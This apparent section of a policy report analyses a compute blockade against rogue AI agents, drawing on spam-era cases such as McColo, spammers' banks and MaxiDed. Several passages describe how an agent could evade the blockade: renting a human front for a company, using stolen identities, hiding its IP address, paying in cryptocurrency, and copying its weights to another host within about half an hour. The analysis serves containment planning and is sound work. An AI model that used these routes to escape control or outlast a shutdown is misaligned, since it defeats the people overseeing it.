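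In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a US appeals court ruled that the government couldn't sanction certain self-running programs for mixing cryptocurrency, because nobody could own them and so they weren't any foreign person's property. Those sanctions rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which was also a main legal basis for the 2024 proposal. A provider that didn't want to comply could make a similar argument about an AI agent, although agents differ from those programs, partly because someone may own the weights.

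Identity checks depend less than bans do on detecting that a customer is an AI. An agent without a human identity would fail a good check, and the provider could refuse it without knowing that it was an AI. The agent would therefore need to steal an identity or find a person to rent for it. If it paid someone to set up a company, that person would own 100% of the company and would truthfully appear as its beneficial owner. The proposal counts only individuals as beneficial owners, so the form has no place for an AI that gives the owner instructions. If the owner were American, the provider wouldn't have to verify the name.

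A law could avoid most of these problems by regulating what runs on the machine. It could forbid providers to knowingly supply computing power to a system that the government has declared out of control, whoever opened the account. The 2024 proposal's definition of "knowledge" would suit this ban because it includes being aware of a high probability and deliberately ignoring the facts. The Kill Switch Act already defines loss of control by an AI system's behaviour, but no American proposal discussed here combines such a definition with a power to give orders to GPU providers. Such a law could also punish people who knowingly rent machines for a rogue agent, which may be more effective than trying to punish the agent.

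### Whether mandates are worth their costs

The main advantage of a mandate is that every provider has to check identities, so none can win customers by being lax, and no large firm has to wait for the others to join first.

A mandate could improve enforcement as well as participation. Suppose that American firms, which have 83% of rentable capacity, now stop half of forbidden rentals and would stop 90% under a mandate (both rates are invented for illustration). Coverage would then rise from about 42% to 75% without any new firms joining. A mandate could therefore be useful even if most of the large clouds would have joined without one.

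A voluntary blockade could start the same day, but a government that already has the legal power to give an order can also act within hours, as happened with Anthropic. Speed is therefore a weaker argument for a voluntary blockade than it seems. Writing the rules is the slow part. Three years passed between Trump's order and the 2024 proposal, and nearly three more have passed without a final rule. The sensible approach is to pass the rules in advance, so that providers already know who their customers are and officials already have the authority to name an account.

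Privacy is a more serious objection than the compliance costs. Providers would hold personal data on all their customers to catch very few agents, and SemiAnalysis' tests suggest that many providers are bad at protecting data. An agent that broke into a small host could steal its identity records and use them to pass the checks at other hosts. It would be safer for a few specialised firms to verify customers and tell providers only whether each customer passed.

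The strongest objection is that agents would move to hosts outside the mandate. Even if all American firms enforced a mandate perfectly, about 1.6 million H100e of rentable capacity would remain, or 8% of the world's installed AI computing power. An agent could start renting there immediately if any machines were free. Honest customers who dislike identity checks might move too. They would fill some of those machines at first, but their money would also help unregulated hosts expand.

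That objection is better answered by extending a mandate to other countries than by having none. An agent using American clouds today can choose from most of the world's capacity. If it had to move, it would have fewer hosts to choose from, and those hosts often have fewer machines and slower connections between them. The United States could also use chip licences to make those hosts adopt similar checks, though this would work better on neoclouds that need Nvidia's next chips than on owners of old A100s who don't plan to buy more chips.

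## What earlier refusals of service by providers achieved

Internet companies and banks have cut off spammers and other criminals many times, often without being legally required to. The results depended less on how many companies refused than on how quickly the customer could replace them. When two network firms disconnected a web host in 2008, the world's spam fell by more than half, but it returned to its old level in about four months. Pressure on banks hurt spammers for longer, because a new bank account took days or weeks to get. GPU rental has relatively few suppliers, as banking for spammers did, but a customer can change GPU hosts almost as fast as a spammer could change web hosts.

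### McColo and the return of spam

McColo was a California hosting firm whose customers included the operators of several large botnets, networks of infected computers that take instructions from a control server. The infected computers sent spam but stopped if they lost contact with the server. Martin (2009), in *Spam levels recover*, attributed more than 75% of the world's daily spam to botnets with control servers at McColo.

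Years of complaints about the web host McColo had achieved nothing. In November 2008 the Washington Post showed its evidence to Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, the two firms that connected McColo to the internet, and both withdrew their service. *Another one bytes the dust*, by the spam-tracking organisation Spamhaus, reports that attempts to deliver spam fell by about 60%. Google (2009) measured a fall of 70%.

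Other reports of the fall in spam ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus thought the low figures came from companies that counted spam only after their filters had blocked most of what botnets sent. In *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, Clayton (2009) studied seven weeks of email at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. He confirmed the fall but found that its size depended on the filter. One filter, which rejected mail to non-existent addresses, caught up to 900,000 messages a day before the shutdown and about 50,000 afterwards. The effect of a compute blockade would be at least as hard to measure, since a count of closed accounts doesn't show how many agents are still running elsewhere.

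The botnets' operators recovered in stages. On the Saturday after the disconnection, McColo got back online through a reseller of the European network Telia, which cancelled the connection within hours. According to the security firm FireEye, quoted in eWeek, that was probably long enough for the operators to move thousands of infected computers to a new control server in Russia. *Botnet Rises from the Ashes* (McNevin, 2008) reported that the Srizbi botnet was running again from servers in Estonia two weeks after the disconnection. The Estonian host then cut it off too, according to Computerwoche, which said Srizbi had earlier sent about half of the world's spam.

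Google found that by January 2009 spam had risen 156% from its low point. Because spam had first fallen 70%, this rise brought it back to about 77% of its original level. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) dates the full recovery to the second half of March. It also describes signs that spammers were building sturdier botnets that each sent less spam, perhaps to avoid drawing attention to a new host.

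McColo was the most successful of several such disconnections:

| Host | Went offline | Fall in spam | Time until spam recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercage | September 2008 | A brief dip | 3 days |
| McColo | November 2008 | 60–70% | About 4 months |
| 3FN | 2009 | 30% | Less than a month |
| Real Host | August 2009 | 30% | 2 days |

The Intercage figure comes from Computerworld's *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered*, and the sizes of the two 2009 falls come from Google's *Q3'09 Spam & Virus Trends from Postini* (2009). Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) concludes that disconnecting hosts was producing diminishing returns and that spam fighters had turned to attacking the botnets directly.

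The McColo disconnection probably worked for longer because so many infected computers were programmed to contact McColo's addresses, and the botnet operators had to redirect them or infect new ones. A rogue agent wouldn't have this problem, because it only needs to start a copy of itself on another machine. Telia's few hours of service are a more relevant warning, because if one provider let an agent back in for an afternoon, it could copy itself to hosts outside the blockade.

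### Why banks were harder to replace than web hosts

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for the service that spammers would find hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam over three months in 2010, visited the advertised sites and recorded which companies supported them. They also placed more than 100 orders for goods such as pills, fake watches and pirated software. The company that issued their payment cards helped them identify which bank collected the money.

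| Service | Largest suppliers' share | Alternatives | Cost or time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain registration | One firm registered almost 40% of domains | About 900 accredited firms | Under $1 for a name |
| Web hosting | One firm hosted just over 10% of web servers | Thousands of hosts and millions of hacked computers | From about $30 a month, on demand |
| Payment | Three banks handled over 95% of the goods | Few banks willing to take the business | Several days to weeks |

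Over 80% of the spam led to sites hosted at just 100 internet addresses, but Levchenko and colleagues thought that attacking those addresses would achieve little because spammers could rent others so cheaply. The banks were also concentrated, but they were slow to replace. When the researchers kept ordering for another four months, many sellers changed banks, but only one bank was new to the list.

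"Click Trajectories", a 2011 study of spam, proposed that American card issuers refuse to pay the banks that served spammers. It argued that investigators could update a list of those banks faster than a seller could open an account at a new one. A good test of any blockade is whether its list can be updated faster than its targets can find new providers.

### What happened when the banks came under pressure

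Visa tightened its rules in 2011, and brand owners began to complain about the accounts through which counterfeit sellers took payment. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tracked the results in *Priceless*. Over two years they completed 429 orders from 40 affiliate programmes, businesses that run online shops and pay spammers a commission. They also obtained data on about 170 complaints, and in all but a handful of cases the account disappeared within 30 days.

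The table shows what happened the next time the researchers ordered from a programme after one of its accounts had gone out of use.

| Next order | After no complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through another bank | 45% | 69% |
| Never succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly forced sellers to change banks, and the share of sellers that stopped taking payments was hardly higher than it was without complaints. But changing banks was expensive, because banks hold back part of a risky seller's revenue for months as security, and a seller that lost its account could forfeit more than $1 million.

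Complaints about pirated software had a much larger effect. One manufacturer pursued every programme that sold its products and complained about each new account as it appeared. After a complaint, 6 of 16 software accounts had no successor, compared with 4 of 32 medicine accounts. Those numbers are small, but sellers' messages support them. One programme announced that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all the software programmes had closed.

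The sellers also adapted. Two programmes selling software kept their accounts by dropping the complaining manufacturer's products, since only a brand's owner could complain about its sale. Pharmacies told the banks they were selling cosmetics or groceries. Some programmes tried to screen out investigators by asking customers for identity documents, but this also drove away real customers. One spammer said only about 10% of his orders were still going through. McCoy reports in *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* that payment firms serving counterfeiters later shared blacklists of suspected investigators.

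### A host that rented from hundreds of others

MaxiDed sold servers on which it openly allowed activities such as spamming and scanning other people's networks. Dutch and Thai police shut it down in May 2018 and seized its records. In *Platforms in Everything*, Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues (2019) used those records to look for a weak point in MaxiDed's supply chain.

MaxiDed ran a marketplace where 14 outside merchants offered servers that they would rent from ordinary hosting companies. It owned no network and took 20% of each sale. Customers didn't know the merchants existed. The servers came from 394 hosting companies, of which 15 supplied half of the servers sold for abuse and 57 supplied 80%.

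Noroozian and colleagues doubted that pressure on MaxiDed's 15 main suppliers would have worked, because the merchants had hundreds of others to choose from. There was also a large surplus, as customers bought only about 20% of the server packages on which merchants allowed abuse. GPU rental is far more concentrated. By the earlier estimates, a compute blockade would need only three firms to cover half of rentable capacity and nine to cover 80%.

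The hosting companies had little chance of recognising MaxiDed's customers. Public registration records for a sample of servers from 22 reputable hosts showed that the host had passed the IP addresses on to someone else in only 24% of cases, and none of the records named MaxiDed. Two merchants made at least 70% of the sales and would have been good targets, but nobody outside MaxiDed could have identified them.

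These records also roughly indicate how well providers enforce their rules, the *e* in the coverage formula. Of the servers sold for abuse, hosts shut down about 20% before the lease ended. If GPU providers did no better, coverage would be about 20% even if all of them joined a blockade. That estimate is probably too low, because MaxiDed's suppliers were reacting to scattered complaints and had no shared list of customers to refuse. But the servers they did shut down had already been running for a while.

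MaxiDed's customers treated servers as disposable. They paid in advance and chose shorter leases for riskier activities, typically 31 days for the riskiest. When a host shut down one of those servers early, the customer typically lost only six days of prepaid use. A rogue agent that rents GPUs by the hour would lose even less.

The typical server on which MaxiDed allowed abuse cost only 40–54% more than one on which it did not. At that premium, an eight-GPU H100 machine that normally rents for $20,600 a month would cost an agent about $29,000–32,000. For the riskiest activities, the typical price was 3.5 times that of an ordinary server, which would bring the machine to about $72,000 a month.

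MaxiDed earned only about $280,000 over seven years, before staff and office costs. Noroozian and colleagues therefore thought that even a small rise in its costs might have made the business unsustainable. This probably doesn't apply to GPUs, because the sums are much larger. A 20% fee on one eight-GPU machine at the normal price would be about $49,000 a year, more than MaxiDed's average annual profit.

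### How GPU rental compares

None of these cases involved GPUs, which are much scarcer than web servers. Spammers could choose from thousands of hosts and millions of hacked computers, while SemiAnalysis lists 323 GPU clouds. New GPU capacity also takes far longer to install than a web server, so if a blockade closed off most of the existing supply, nobody could quickly replace it.

If a host outside the blockade has a free machine, an agent can move there without waiting for new capacity. Copying Kimi K3's 1.56 TB of weights over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 21 minutes. In Hyperstack's test, the model was ready 11 minutes after the software started. An agent that already had an account elsewhere could therefore be running again in about half an hour.

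The effect of such a short delay is easy to calculate. If an agent runs for a time *r* before a provider closes its account, and needs a time *s* to start again elsewhere, it is running for this fraction of the time:

*r* / (*r* + *s*)

If providers take a day to find the agent and it needs half an hour to move, it runs 98% of the time. If moving took five days, the time spammers needed to open a new payment account, the agent would run only 17% of the time. An agent that kept a spare machine running would lose no time.

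Practice also shortens the delay. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) studied two waves of police seizures of websites that sell attacks on other sites. After the first wave, 25 of the 48 services returned, half of them within 19 hours. The nine services that lost their addresses in both waves typically needed 27 hours to return the first time and one hour the second. They had also become less dependent on American companies. The police seized web addresses, which are easier to replace than GPUs, but an agent could prepare for a second refusal in the same way.

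A blockade would therefore have to close the agent's current account and stop it from opening another. The software manufacturer came closest to doing this with the banks, by complaining about every new account. Providers could share the identities and payment details of customers they had refused, though an agent with a supply of stolen identities could keep switching to ones not yet on the list.

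Finding the next account would also be harder. An investigator could identify a spammer's bank by buying something for a few tens of dollars, whereas no equivalent purchase reveals where an agent runs. Companies the agent deals with may see its machine's internet address, which would point to the host, but the agent can hide that address by connecting through other computers.

Visa could fine banks that ignored complaints, or bar them from its network. GPU rental has no network that every provider must belong to. The nearest substitute is US control over chip exports, which is weaker against hosts that don't need new chips.

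The payment studies suggest that a blockade could also target the agent's money. At the rental prices given earlier, running one copy of Kimi K3 on 32 H100s costs roughly $47,000–82,000 a month, so an agent without stolen funds would have to earn a steady income. If the accounts receiving that income were frozen, the agent might take longer to recover than if it lost a server. Cryptocurrency makes blocking payments less reliable than it was in 2011. MaxiDed accepted bitcoin and added eight more cryptocurrencies around the end of 2017, while PayPal was becoming harder for it to use.

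The state of the GPU market could matter as much as any of these measures. In early 2026, when on-demand machines had sold out, an agent that lost its server might have waited days or weeks for another, much as a spammer might when looking for a new bank. During a glut like the one in 2025, the agent could have moved to another server within an hour.
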